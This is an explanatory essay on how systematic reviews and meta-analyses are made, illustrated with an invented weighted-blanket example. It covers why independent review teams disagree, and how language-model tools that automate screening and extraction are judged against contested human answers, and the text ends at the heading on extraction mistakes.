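# Judging automated systematic reviews when expert reviewers disagree

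## How a systematic review is made and which steps are automated

In a systematic review, researchers state a question, write down their methods in advance, and then find, select, appraise and combine every study that qualifies. Such reviews are best established in medicine, where many small trials of one treatment can give conflicting results while doctors and guideline panels need a single answer. *Leveraging artificial intelligence for evidence synthesis* (Nussbaumer-Streit, Streit and Porritt, 2026) reports that a review can take a year or longer. Much of the interest in automation comes from this delay.

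Cochrane, the best-known producer of health reviews, is an international organisation that dates from 1993 and is a registered charity in the United Kingdom, according to WHO's *The Cochrane Library* (2014). Its chief executive, Karla Soares-Weiser, writes in *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI* that it accepts no commercial funding. Cochrane also publishes a handbook of review methods that many outside teams follow. Cochrane's *Searching for studies* (2022) lists ten steps, from defining the question to updating the finished review. The following example, including its numbers, is invented and covers the steps where reviewers most often have to make decisions.

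### From a question to three trials

Suppose a team wants to know whether weighted blankets help people sleep. The question is too vague to work with until they specify which people, what the blankets are compared with, and what counts as better sleep. Reviewers usually do this with PICO, which stands for population, intervention, comparison and outcome. *Determining the scope of the review and the questions it will address* (Thomas, Kneale and colleagues, 2024) recommends PICO for setting out what a review will include. Here the population is adults with chronic insomnia, the intervention is a blanket of at least six kilograms, the comparison is an ordinary blanket, and the outcome is minutes of sleep per night after about a month. The team writes this into a protocol, a plan that also gives the eligibility criteria, such as including only randomised trials. According to Cochrane (2024),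 fixing those criteria beforehand is one of the features that separate a systematic review from a narrative one.

No document can show that six kilograms is the right threshold, and the people who will use the review have as much right to choose the threshold as the reviewers do. Once the protocol is written, though, anyone can check later decisions against it.

The team then uses the PICO terms to search databases such as MEDLINE and Embase, which return records, each a title with an abstract. Suppose 1,000 records remain after the team removes duplicates. Another person can rerun the search to see whether it returns the same records. It is harder to judge whether the search terms were good enough, because the results don't show which relevant studies the search missed.

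Screening takes two passes. The reviewers discard 980 records based on titles and abstracts, then read the remaining 20 papers in full and keep three trials, from Leeds, Oslo and Lima. They can settle most of these decisions by checking the paper. For example, if the investigators let participants choose their own blanket, the study was not a randomised trial, and a reviewer who includes it has made a mistake. The Lima trial is harder to judge because it recruited people who had "slept badly for some months", with no diagnosis, and the protocol requires chronic insomnia without defining it.

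Most of the later argument depends on the distinction between factual errors and judgements. A factual error is a decision or number that the study report and the review's written rules show to be wrong, such as the decision to include the study without randomisation. A judgement, such as the decision to include Lima, is one that the report and the rules leave open, so competent reviewers can differ. A more exact protocol would have made the Lima decision a matter of fact, so the boundary depends partly on how much the team wrote down.

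### Extracting results and rating bias

In data extraction, reviewers fill in a form with the facts and numbers the review needs from the three full reports. They also link papers that describe the same trial, because otherwise they may count its participants twice. Some numbers have to be calculated. The Oslo paper gives a difference of 5 minutes in favour of the weighted blanket, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.8 to 14.8, but leaves out the standard error, the measure of uncertainty needed for pooling. The standard error has one correct value, which an extractor can calculate and anyone can check by dividing the width of the interval, 19.6, by 3.92 (twice 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% interval) to get 5.

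The Oslo investigators measured sleep at three weeks, when the difference was 5 minutes, and at five weeks, when it was 2. The review protocol gives the time point only as "about a month", which could mean either. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) point out in *Collecting data* that study reports often contain several results for one outcome, and that results can vary a great deal depending on which is chosen. They advise ranking the acceptable measures and time points in the protocol, which this team did not do.

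Reviewers next rate the risk of bias, which is how far a trial's design or conduct could have distorted its result. For randomised trials, Cochrane recommends a tool called RoB 2, which *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. The tool covers five sources of bias: the randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, the measurement of the outcome, and the selection of which result to report. For each, reviewers answer a set of "signalling questions" with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. An algorithm uses the answers to propose a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which the reviewers may override if they give a reason.

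In all three blanket trials the participants measured the outcome themselves by keeping sleep diaries, and they could hardly fail to notice the weight of their blanket. A reviewer can therefore tell from the paper that the people measuring the outcome knew which treatment they had. But the paper contains little evidence about whether that knowledge is likely to have influenced what they wrote down. One reviewer answers "probably yes" and another "probably no", and neither can point to a sentence that proves the other wrong.

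### Pooling the results

Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, open their account of pooling with the heading "Do not start here!", since a pooled number is only as good as the steps before it. Meta-analysis takes one effect estimate and one standard error from each trial and produces a single summary estimate with its own interval. Adding up all the participants as though they belonged to one big trial would break the randomisation, as Cochrane's *Introduction to meta analysis* explains, and a simple average would give a tiny trial the same say as a large one. The common solution is the inverse-variance method, which weights each trial by one divided by the square of its standard error:

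pooled estimate = sum of (estimate × weight) ÷ sum of weights, where weight = 1 ÷ (standard error)²

| Trial | Extra minutes of sleep | Standard error | Weight | Estimate × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 20 | 10 | 0.0100 | 0.200 |
| Oslo | 5 | 5 | 0.0400 | 0.200 |
| Lima | 30 | 20 | 0.0025 | 0.075 |
| Sum | | | 0.0525 | 0.475 |

Dividing 0.475 by 0.0525 gives a pooled estimate of 9.0 minutes. The simple average is 18.3, but the Oslo trial, the most precise, carries 76% of the weight and lowers the result. The standard error of the pooled estimate is one divided by the square root of the summed weights, or 4.4 minutes, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 17.6 minutes. Because the interval excludes zero, the team could report that weighted blankets lengthen sleep a little.

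Readers can fully check the arithmetic, but not the inputs or the choice of model. The calculation above is a fixed-effect analysis, which is valid if every trial estimates the same underlying effect. A random-effects analysis assumes that the trials estimate different but related effects. In its simplest version, the DerSimonian and Laird method, the analyst estimates the variance between trials from the spread of their results (47.6 here) and adds it to each trial's squared standard error, which makes the trials' weights more equal. The next table shows how each change, made on its own, affects the blanket review.

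| Version of the review | Pooled estimate (minutes) | 95% confidence interval | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.0 | 0.5 to 17.6 | |
| Extractor enters Lima as −30 by mistake | 6.2 | −2.4 to 14.7 | Factual error |
| Oslo at five weeks instead of three, same standard error | 6.8 | −1.8 to 15.3 | Judgement |
| Lima left out | 8.0 | −0.8 to 16.8 | Judgement |
| Random-effects model | 11.9 | −1.1 to 24.9 | Judgement |

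Every change brings zero inside the interval, so a team could now write that the trials do not establish a benefit. The example is designed to be fragile, and the result of a review of thirty large trials would barely change. A reader who saw only the pooled results of 6.2 and 6.8 could not tell which came from a mistake and which from a defensible choice. Deeks and colleagues recommend sensitivity analyses, in which reviewers rerun the pooling under the alternatives and report whether the finding holds.

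The last step is to rate how much confidence the answer deserves. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) sets out GRADE, the system most health reviewers use, which has four levels of certainty (high, moderate, low and very low). Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers then lower it for any of five reasons: risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness (the studies do not quite address the question), imprecision, and publication bias (studies with unwelcome results stay unpublished). The blanket team might take off one level because of the diaries and another because the interval runs from half a minute to nearly eighteen minutes, and finish at low. A team less worried about the diaries would finish at moderate. Schünemann and colleagues acknowledge that the rating is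 a judgement made within a transparent structure, and they require reviewers to justify it in writing.

### Why two people do the same work

A single reviewer can make mistakes and be biased, so reviews rely on dual review, in which two people do a step independently and then resolve their differences. Cochrane makes this mandatory for the final decision on which studies are eligible, and desirable for the first screening of titles and abstracts. Li and colleagues also make it mandatory for extracting outcome data, where peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely catch mistakes. They describe their evidence for duplicate extraction as indirect, but it includes a study in which two independent extractors made fewer errors than one extractor whose work a second person checked.

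Dual review works because two people seldom make the same mistake. If one enters Lima as −30 and the other as 30, they notice the mismatch and both recheck the paper. According to Li and colleagues, most disagreements between extractors are of this sort and are easy to resolve. Dual review is weaker when both people misread the paper in the same way, since no mismatch appears. It also can't establish that a judgement is correct. Two reviewers who disagree about Lima's vague description of recruitment will reach some agreement, perhaps with a third person arbitrating, but another pair might well agree on the opposite.

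Measuring the performance of a human or machine screener requires a reference standard, a set of answers treated as correct. Suppose the standard is the 20 records the team passed on to full-text reading, and a new screener works through the same 1,000 records.

| | Reference: keep | Reference: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener keeps | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Screener rejects | 2 | 931 | 933 |
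| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of eligible records that the screener keeps, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of ineligible records that the screener rejects, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Sensitivity usually matters more at this stage, because the 49 records kept by mistake only take somebody time to read, while the two rejected by mistake drop out of the review, probably for good.

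The screener and the reference agree on 949 records, or 94.9%, which sounds excellent until one notices that a screener who rejected everything would agree on 98%. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their usual share of records but chose them at random. Here it is 0.067 × 0.020 + 0.933 × 0.980, or 0.916, which gives a kappa of about 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The screener who rejected everything would score exactly 0. Kappa measures only agreement, so two raters who make the same mistakes will score well on it.

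### What language models now do

Software has helped with screening for years. Cochrane's Screen4Me workflow, for example, combines a classifier that identifies randomised trials with screening by a crowd of volunteers. Large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate text in reply to written instructions, widened the range of steps that software can attempt. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* explains that a user can give such a model a new task with a prompt, whereas older tools typically needed training data for each application. In a typical workflow, the model drafts the search terms, screens each record against the eligibility criteria, reads the full papers, fills in the extraction form and proposes risk-of-bias ratings. *meta-pipe* (2026), whose developers built one of the six tools it compares,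 lists all six as using AI for title-and-abstract screening and at least some data extraction, but only three for searching, three for full-text screening and two for risk of bias. One of those two is otto-SR, the subject of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. AI can now attempt the pooling as well. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that starts from a question in ordinary language and produces a finished meta-analysis, with checks for publication bias.

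Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues see promise for AI in procedural tasks such as screening and structured extraction. They distinguish these from work that needs interpretation, such as turning evidence into recommendations, and consider learning how AI can best support that work one of the field's most important challenges. This division is sensible as a rough guide, but nearly every step of the blanket review involved an open decision, including the supposedly procedural steps. A system that screens records or extracts numbers has to make such decisions, even if no one notices.

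This makes the systems awkward to test. The usual method is to take a finished human review as the reference standard and count how often the machine matches it. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had two language models extract 48 items from each of eight studies in a published review of knee surgery in children, and scored the output against a gold standard fixed beforehand. A careful human answer is probably close to the truth for an item such as the number of patients. But with a decision like whether to include the Lima trial, a system that leaves the trial out loses a point if the answer key comes from a team that kept it, and gains one if that team left it out too. Separate teams reviewing the same question often end up with different studies, numbers and conclusions, so the human answers used to grade these systems are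 themselves in dispute.

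## How often reviews of the same question disagree

Researchers now publish so many reviews that several teams often work on the same question. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* (2026) counts more than 35,000 studies from 2025 with "meta-analysis" in the title, compared with 422 from 2000. At least 24 systematic reviews, for example, have looked at whether vitamin D supplements prevent fractures, and many of them conflict. Researchers can measure disagreement by comparing existing reviews, or by asking a new team to repeat an old review and seeing whether it gets the same answer.

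Two reviews of the same question are discordant when they report different results or draw different conclusions for the same outcome. Often they also include different studies, but that alone may not matter. For example, if one review of weighted blankets included three trials and another added a tiny fourth, the pooled result would hardly change. Two teams can also pool the same studies and get different results, because they extracted different numbers or chose different models. Even when their results are nearly the same, they can disagree about what to tell doctors.

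Studies of discordance count differences in included trials, pooled results and direction of effect separately, so their percentages are easy to misread. In the same set of paired reviews, it could be that most trials appear in only one review of each pair, a third of the pairs differ in their pooled results, and hardly any pairs have results in opposite directions.

### Published reviews matched on their question

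Useem, Brennan and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic Differences between Cochrane and Non-Cochrane Meta-Analyses on the Same Topic*, started with 291 Cochrane reviews on heart and vascular disease. For each, they looked for a non-Cochrane review of the same condition, treatment and outcome, published within five years of it. They found 40 pairs of reviews, all pooling randomised trials with a yes-or-no outcome such as death or stroke.

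The 40 pairs of reviews included 344 trials in total. Of these, 129 appeared in both kinds of review, 111 only in the Cochrane reviews, and 104 only in the other reviews, so 62.5% appeared on one side alone. If we treated the Cochrane lists as the answer key, as developers do when they test screening software, the other reviews would have a sensitivity of 54% (129 of 240). With the roles reversed, the Cochrane reviews would have a sensitivity of 55%. Either score would make a screening program look useless, even though these scores come from experienced human teams.

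Some of this gap comes from the reviews' dates, since a review from 2005 can't include a trial from 2008. Among the pairs whose lists of trials Useem and colleagues could compare, 32 had lists that differed. The order of publication could not explain the differences in 15 of those pairs. It could explain them in the other 17, though that doesn't prove it was the cause.

The pooled results were closer than the lists of trials, but 15 of the 40 pairs (37.5%) still disagreed in some way:

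| Disagreement | Pairs |
|---|---|
| One result statistically significant, the other not | 7 |
| Same direction, but one effect at least twice as large | 3 |
| Opposite directions, or an effect in one review and none in the other | 5 |

These categories are fairly crude. Leaving the Lima trial out of the blanket review would count as a discrepancy here, because zero then falls inside the interval, although nobody would notice the missing minute of sleep. The count of opposite directions ignores statistical significance, so a relative risk of 0.98 in one review and 1.02 in the other would qualify. (A relative risk is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the control group, so 1 means no difference.)

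Useem and colleagues also deliberately left relative risks and odds ratios unconverted, because an ordinary reader wouldn't convert them either. If 40% of untreated patients die and 20% of treated patients do, the relative risk is 0.50 but the odds ratio is 0.375, from the same data. The study's figure of 37.5% is therefore best read as the share of pairs in which a reader could come away with a different message depending on which review they read, not as an estimate of how often one of the two teams was wrong.

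The reviews from outside Cochrane also reported larger and less precise effects on average. In the three pairs where one effect was at least double the other, the reviews with the larger effect had 130 citations, compared with 32 for the other reviews in those pairs. Three pairs are too few to prove much, but if the pattern is general, the more optimistic of two conflicting reviews will also be better known.

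Another set of 24 pairs, which matched Cochrane and other reviews of physical activity programmes, showed more disagreement. Only one pair reported the same pooled effect. The non-Cochrane effects were 13% higher on average, and in four pairs one effect was more than twice the other. Only one pair included exactly the same trials, and its pooled results still differed because the teams had extracted different numbers from those trials.

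Only two of the 24 pairs gave matching numbers for all the trials they shared. In 13 pairs, the non-Cochrane review reported too little to compare the numbers, so the two matches come from at most 11 pairs. A single differing number in one shared trial was enough for a pair not to match. Some differences arose because the teams read eligibility criteria differently, which happened in 14 pairs. Others came from the search strategy, the criteria themselves, or whether two people had screened the records. Poor reporting often hid the cause, and the differences between the lists of trials could be fully explained for only nine pairs.

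Reviews of the same question can differ in their trials and methods without giving very different answers. *Exploring discrepancies in the findings of 20 systematic reviews addressing the same PICO question* describes 20 reviews that Khamis, El Moheb and colleagues found while preparing a Cochrane review of the same question about implantable defibrillators, devices that shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. All 20 dated from 2017. Only seven included all six relevant trials, and search dates can't explain the omissions because every team had searched after the last trial came out. Half the reviews pooled relative risks, while others pooled odds ratios or hazard ratios (which compare how quickly deaths occur in the two groups). Some teams used fixed-effect models and others random-effects models, some chose different follow-up times, and some made mistakes in copying or reporting numbers.

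Despite these differences, the pooled estimates for death from any cause had a standard deviation of only 4%, roughly the gap between a relative risk of 0.80 and one of 0.83. This is probably because the reviews mostly pooled the same few trials, so missing a small trial or using a different model could not change the result much. A spread of 4% could still change whether a borderline result is statistically significant, and Khamis and colleagues call it debatable whether the discrepancies matter for interpretation. But the case shows that counting disagreements over individual decisions can greatly exaggerate how much reviews disagree about the answer.

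### Similar results, different conclusions

Reviews can also disagree in their conclusions when their estimates are similar. In *Cochrane reviews compared with industry-supported and other meta-analyses of the same drugs*, Jørgensen, Hilden and Gøtzsche matched 24 Cochrane reviews with other meta-analyses of the same drugs. Eight of the others had industry support, and seven of those eight drew a conclusion. All seven recommended the experimental drug without reservations. None of the matching Cochrane reviews did, although the estimated effects were similar on average. Anyone who compared only the pooled estimates would have missed this difference in recommendations, which mattered most to a prescribing doctor.

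Money is an obvious possible cause of that disagreement, but people can disagree this much without it. In *The interpretation of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (2008), Shrier and colleagues gave the same evidence to eight researchers who had all published systematic reviews or meta-analyses. The evidence was about intravenous magnesium after a heart attack, on which earlier meta-analyses and one very large trial had conflicted. The researchers received it in six packages, in the order the trials had appeared. Each package contained the new trial reports, an updated meta-analysis with both fixed-effect and random-effects results, and summaries of what doctors knew at the time. After each package, the researchers answered whether magnesium was now proven effective, whether it eventually would be, and whether they would recommend it.

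By the tenth trial, the evidence for the treatment looked good. The ten trials had 3,685 patients in total and largely agreed with one another, and their pooled odds ratio was about 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.81, random-effects model). Five of the eight researchers considered the treatment proven, two were unsure and one disagreed. One of the sceptics wanted another large trial because most of the existing ones were small. Another thought the effect was too large to believe and suspected that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

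The next package included ISIS-4, a trial of about 50,000 patients that found no benefit. It dominated the fixed-effect analysis, and the pooled effect disappeared. The random-effects analysis weighted the trials more equally, so the smaller trials still had a large influence and the benefit remained significant. Five researchers now agreed that magnesium worked and three disagreed. For almost the whole experiment, they were split four to four on whether to recommend it.

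The split arose among eight people from one university's network, on one topic chosen partly because it was contentious, so it is weak evidence of how often such disagreements occur. Differences in the trials, extracted data or pooled results cannot explain it, because all eight had the same ones. They also had instructions to ignore anything else they knew. They disagreed about how much to trust small trials and how much evidence a doctor needs before acting. A more careful search or a second data extractor would not have resolved either disagreement.

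### Repeating a review on purpose

When published reviews disagree, the teams may not have been answering quite the same question. Commissioning the same review twice is a cleaner test. The Yale Open Data Access Project did this for rhBMP-2, a protein that stimulates bone growth. Surgeons use it in spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae, as an alternative to a graft of the patient's own bone. After a controversy over possible harms, including cancer, the manufacturer Medtronic agreed in 2011 to hand over its data. The project gave individual data on 2,091 patients in 17 trials to two leading review centres, at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University. The centres had the same aims, funding and deadlines, but they wrote their own protocols and did not communicate with each other.

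*Comparison of two independent systematic reviews* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) compared the results from two centres, York and Oregon. Both analysed the same 11 randomised trials, and York also obtained patient data for a twelfth that Medtronic had not funded. York pooled all types of fusion surgery in its main analysis because it had found no sign that the effect differed between them. Oregon analysed the surgical approaches separately because they differ in practice and risks. It had enough trials to pool results for two approaches, surgery through the front of the body and surgery through the back.

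| Outcome | York (95% confidence interval) | Oregon (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion at 24 months, relative risk | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25) | Front: 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24); back: 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) |
| Physical health score, 0 to 100, difference in points | 1.93 (0.63 to 3.22) | Front: 3.68 (0.86 to 6.49); back: 1.10 (−0.6 to 2.86) |
| Cancer up to 24 months, relative risk | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
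| Cancer up to 48 months, relative risk | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

York concluded that rhBMP-2 "increases fusion rates", though with little benefit in pain relief, while Oregon concluded that it had "no proven clinical advantage over bone graft". But their fusion estimates hardly conflict. York's estimate of 1.14 lies between Oregon's two, and its whole interval fits inside Oregon's interval for surgery through the back. Oregon split the trials, which left fewer patients in each group and widened the intervals until they included 1.

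Low and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to this split, which is probably the largest part of the explanation but may not be all of it. Pooling Oregon's two fusion estimates by the inverse-variance method, using the logarithm of the relative risk, gives a relative risk of about 1.10, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.25. That interval still includes 1, so York's extra trial or the different statistical models may also have contributed.

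The two centres' cancer results differ because only Oregon reported the result at 24 months, when the increase in cancer was significant. At 48 months their results were close, and neither found a significant increase. Both centres warned that the evidence was uncertain, but Oregon's conclusion gave the risk more prominence.

Neither team is clearly wrong. Pooling gives a more precise answer to a broad question, but a surgeon who performs only one of the operations might prefer Oregon's version. The researchers who compared the reviews, including a member of each team, could not agree on how to interpret the two sets of conclusions.

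In the rhBMP-2 project, two teams designed their own analyses. REPRISE, a research project on the reproducibility of systematic reviews, tested the narrower question of whether a second team could follow the first team's methods and get the same result. Matthew Page of Monash University coordinated its final study, which a journal accepted in November 2025. His team took ten health reviews from a sample of 300 published in November 2020. To qualify, a review had to report its full search strategies and the data behind its first meta-analysis, which could contain no more than ten studies. The reviews were therefore small and unusually well documented.

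Two information specialists, each with more than 25 years' experience, tried to rerun 46 database searches and succeeded with 45. About half of the rerun searches that had a reported count returned a number of records that differed from the original by more than 10%. The two specialists' counts differed from each other by more than 10% in 14 of the 45. The likely reasons were errors in the search syntax, limits that the original reviewers hadn't reported, and differences between database platforms.

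Two other researchers repeated the meta-analyses without seeing the original results. They received the eligibility criteria and the full text of every article that the original reviewers had included or listed as excluded. They each decided independently whether an article was eligible, then agreed on an answer. Their decisions differed from the original reviewers' on 13 of 185 articles (kappa 0.82). They then extracted the data and recalculated the pooled result.

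Page's team called a meta-analysis fully replicable if the new estimate and the width of its confidence interval were both within 10% of the original. The team compared ratios on the logarithmic scale, so under this strict standard, a replicated relative risk of 0.82 would fail if the original was 0.80. The team separately counted a difference as meaningful if the direction of the effect or its statistical significance changed.

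| Stage of the replication | Not fully replicable | Meaningfully different |
|---|---|---|
| Blind to the original results | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| After unblinding and correction | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| After unblinding, with sensitivity analyses | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The only meaningful difference at the blind stage arose because the replicators made a wrong decision about one study. The original reviewers had excluded it because its follow-up was much longer than that of the other studies, but the study coordinator had not told the replicators this reason. The mistake is therefore little evidence about the review itself.

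After unblinding, the team investigated every discrepancy and corrected its own errors. Of the 27 differences in extracted data, nine were trivial effects of software and seven came from reading values off graphs. Another seven arose because the review had not specified which of several eligible results to use, which is also why the Oslo trial had two possible answers. Only three were errors by the original reviewers, and one remained unexplained.

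The fall from one meaningful difference to none is reassuring, but it came after the replicators could see the original answers and settle open questions the way the original team had. The corrected figures therefore show that the results can be reached with full information, while the blind figures are closer to what a reader could do with the published report. Although no meaningful differences remained, two pooled results depended on estimated data. In one meta-analysis, the replicators had estimated some trial results from survival curves, using an algorithm that is unreliable when the trial report omits certain numbers. Without those estimates, the pooled result lost its statistical significance. In another, they added a trial whose averages they had to estimate from medians and ranges, and the pooled effect changed direction. With only ten reviews, finding no meaningful differences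 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 28%.

An older study, *Errors in the conduct of systematic reviews of pharmacological interventions for irritable bowel syndrome* (2010) by Ford, Guyatt and colleagues, found more serious problems in eight meta-analyses of drug treatments. They applied each review's own eligibility criteria, looked for trials that the reviewers had missed, and extracted the data again. In five of the eight, between 13% and 29% of the included trials were ineligible. Six had missed eligible trials, 17 different trials in total, and all eight contained extraction errors.

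Recalculation changed the pooled effect by at least 10% in five of the 16 results, and changed the statistical significance of four more. So 25% of these results were meaningfully different by the REPRISE definition, compared with none of the ten in REPRISE after correction. Ford and colleagues treated their recalculated figures as accurate, and a third team might have disputed some of their decisions. But including a trial that fails a review's written criteria is a mistake, and judgement alone is unlikely to explain so many discrepancies.

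### Why matched reviews diverge more than replications

The gap between these studies makes more sense when one looks at what the second team had to decide for itself.

| Comparison | Held in common | Left to each team |
|---|---|---|
| Matched published reviews | Condition, treatment and outcome | Exact question, date, search, selection, extraction, analysis and conclusions |
| rhBMP-2 | Aims, Medtronic's patient data, funding and time | Protocol, additional trials, analysis and conclusions |
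| Irritable bowel syndrome | Question and eligibility criteria | Search for missed trials, selection and extraction |
| REPRISE | Question, eligibility criteria and candidate articles | Full-text selection, extraction and calculation |
| Magnesium | Everything up to the pooled results | Conclusions |

People who replicate a review use its definitions of which patients count, which dose is high enough and how long the follow-up should be. Two published reviews can match on condition, treatment and outcome and still differ on all of these. For instance, a Canadian task force and Cochrane reached different conclusions about vaccinating the general public, but the Canadian review covered healthy adults and children while Cochrane's covered only healthy adults. Such reviews can be called discordant only if "the same question" is defined loosely.

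Replicators also follow the original team's rules, at least as far as the team wrote them down. Where the rules were incomplete, the REPRISE replicators diverged from the original reviewers, and after unblinding, many of those differences could be traced to a missing instruction. Most reviews would be harder to repeat than the ten in REPRISE. In a sample of 41 health reviews, fewer than a third gave enough detail for an outsider to repeat the decisions about which included studies belonged in each analysis.

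Which articles the reviewers can choose from may matter just as much. The REPRISE team reran the searches but did not screen the results. Its replicators chose from articles that the original team had selected for full-text reading, so they could not find trials that the original team had missed in its search or rejected on the abstract. Ford and colleagues looked for such trials and found 17. This may be one reason their results changed more, although their reviews were also older and had not been selected for good reporting.

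Replications probably understate how much two independent teams would disagree, because they take so many of their decisions from the original review, while matched reviews probably overstate it, because some of their differences reflect different questions or later trials. The true figure for two competent teams starting on the same day, with the same question in ordinary words, should lie between the two. The REPRISE protocol planned for 15 teams to each replicate the same two reviews, which would have helped to estimate that figure. In the published study, one team replicated ten reviews instead.

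The same reasoning applies to software. A program that screens a fixed set of records against a finished protocol is much like a replicator. AutoSynthesis, which starts from a question in ordinary language, is closer to a rival team, so its results would differ from a published review more often than the screening program's, even if it made no factual errors.

### Choosing between discordant reviews

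A doctor who finds two conflicting reviews still has to treat the patient. In 1997 Jadad, Cook and Browman published a decision procedure for this situation, now known as the Jadad algorithm. It asks a series of questions about the reviews:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Do the reviews ask the same question? | Check whether they include the same trials | Choose the review closest to the decision at hand |
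| Do they include the same trials? | Check whether they are of equal quality | Check whether they have the same selection criteria |
| If the trials are the same, are the reviews of equal quality? | Compare data extraction, differences between the trials, and pooling methods | Choose the review of higher quality |
| If the trials differ, are the selection criteria the same? | Compare the searches and how each team applied the criteria | Compare publication status, quality of the trials, language restrictions and use of individual patient data |

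Suppose two blanket reviews address the same question with the same criteria, but only one includes the Lima trial. The user then ends up comparing how well each team searched and how it applied the criteria. This could show that a team overlooked Lima or screened carelessly, but it would not settle whether Lima's participants had chronic insomnia.

In *How can clinicians choose between conflicting and discordant systematic reviews?* (2022), Lunny and colleagues tested whether different people using the algorithm choose the same review. They found 21 papers whose authors had used it to pick the best of several discordant reviews, mostly on bone and joint conditions. One team member removed the authors' choices from the papers, and others then applied the algorithm using detailed rules the team had agreed beforehand. They chose a different review in 13 of the 21 cases.

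The disagreement was largely due to the algorithm's instructions. One instruction is to compare "publication status", which Lunny and colleagues took to mean whether a review had included unpublished trials, while several of the other authors took it to mean how recent the review was. Twelve of the 21 papers did not follow the steps in order, and about half added other criteria, such as who had funded the reviews.

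The reviews the two teams chose gave answers in the same direction in 18 of the 21 cases. In eight of those 18, both teams had chosen the same review, so agreement was guaranteed. When the teams chose different reviews, the answers agreed in direction in 10 of 13 cases. This is a weak form of agreement, because a trivial benefit and a large one count as the same direction, and a doctor might reasonably act only on the large one.

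The exercise also exposed a flaw in the algorithm's design. Under the algorithm, review quality counts only if the reviews include exactly the same trials. This was not true in any of the 21 cases, so quality never affected the decision. When Lunny and colleagues rated the reviews separately, they judged 57 of 98 to be at high risk of bias, including roughly a third of those that either team had selected as the best evidence.

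Some of the same researchers planned an automated replacement, *WISEST (WhIch Systematic Evidence Synthesis is besT)*. A developer's page describes it as a generative AI model that assesses the quality of reviews and explains each decision. In the meantime, Lunny and colleagues advise readers to prefer the review that best fits their question, has the most recent search, includes the most trials and has the lowest risk of bias. This advice is sensible when one review is best on all four criteria, but when the newest review also has the highest risk of bias, readers have to decide which matters more and may again choose differently.

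## Factual errors in screening and data extraction

Some of the disagreement between reviews comes from factual errors. To prove one, a checker has to point to the place where the review conflicts with the study report or with the review's own written rules. For example, the checker could point to the line of the Lima paper that gives 30 where the extractor entered −30. Omitting a result can also be a factual error if the protocol asks for it and the paper reports it.

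A mismatch alone doesn't prove an error. Reviewers sometimes get unpublished figures from a trial's investigators, which can be right even when they differ from the paper. The checker may also have misread the paper, as the REPRISE replicators sometimes did. *EviStreams* (2026), which describes an AI extraction tool, attributes only 298 of 1,003 mismatches between the tool's answers and human answers to errors by the tool. In another 22 cases, the person checking could not tell which answer was right.

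### Mistakes in screening

Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, studied 25 reviews from one American review centre. Two people had independently screened the titles and abstracts of 139,467 records, and a record went on to full-text reading if either of them wanted to keep it. Wang and colleagues counted a screener's decision as an error if it differed from the review's final list of included studies. By this definition, 10.76% of the decisions were errors (95% confidence interval 7.43% to 14.09%), and the average ranged from about 6% to 21% across clinical areas.

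The study was designed to measure false inclusions and false exclusions, but it reports only the combined rate. Its other figures allow a rough split. On average, 5.48% of records ended up in the final review. At least one of the two screeners must have kept each of these records, so at most one of the two decisions on it was a false exclusion. False exclusions are therefore at most 2.74% of all decisions, which leaves at least 8.02% as false inclusions. This means at least about three-quarters of the errors were decisions to keep records that the team later dropped.

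Many of these were probably not mistakes. If an abstract about weighted blankets doesn't mention how the investigators assigned participants to groups, a careful screener keeps it and checks the full paper. If the study turns out not to be randomised, that decision counts as an error, although nothing in the abstract showed it to be wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that poor abstracts may have made some errors unavoidable.

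The same definition hides the most serious mistakes. When both screeners reject an eligible study, it never reaches the final list, so both decisions count as correct. This study treated the review's own answer as the truth, so its error rate measures how often one person's first decision differed from the team's last one. A screener who rejected every record would have an error rate of only 5.48%, about half that of the human reviewers. Wang and colleagues suggest that software with an error rate similar to humans' may be good enough, but this would be safe only if the software made the same kinds of errors.

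Counting missed studies requires a list of eligible studies that doesn't depend on the people being tested. In one randomised trial, 280 people on Cochrane's crowdsourcing platform screened abstracts that two published reviews had already assessed. A single screener missed 13% of the relevant studies on average. If two such screeners made unrelated mistakes, they would both miss only about 2% of the relevant studies. But their mistakes are probably related, because an abstract that leaves out the crucial fact can mislead both. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* found only three studies of why screeners wrongly reject records, two of which mentioned uninformative abstracts.

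The share of studies a single screener misses also varies widely. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites an earlier review in which single screeners missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range from 0 to 58%. It found only two other studies of whether missed studies affected the conclusions. One found no change, and the other found substantial changes in three of six screenings.

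### Mistakes in extraction

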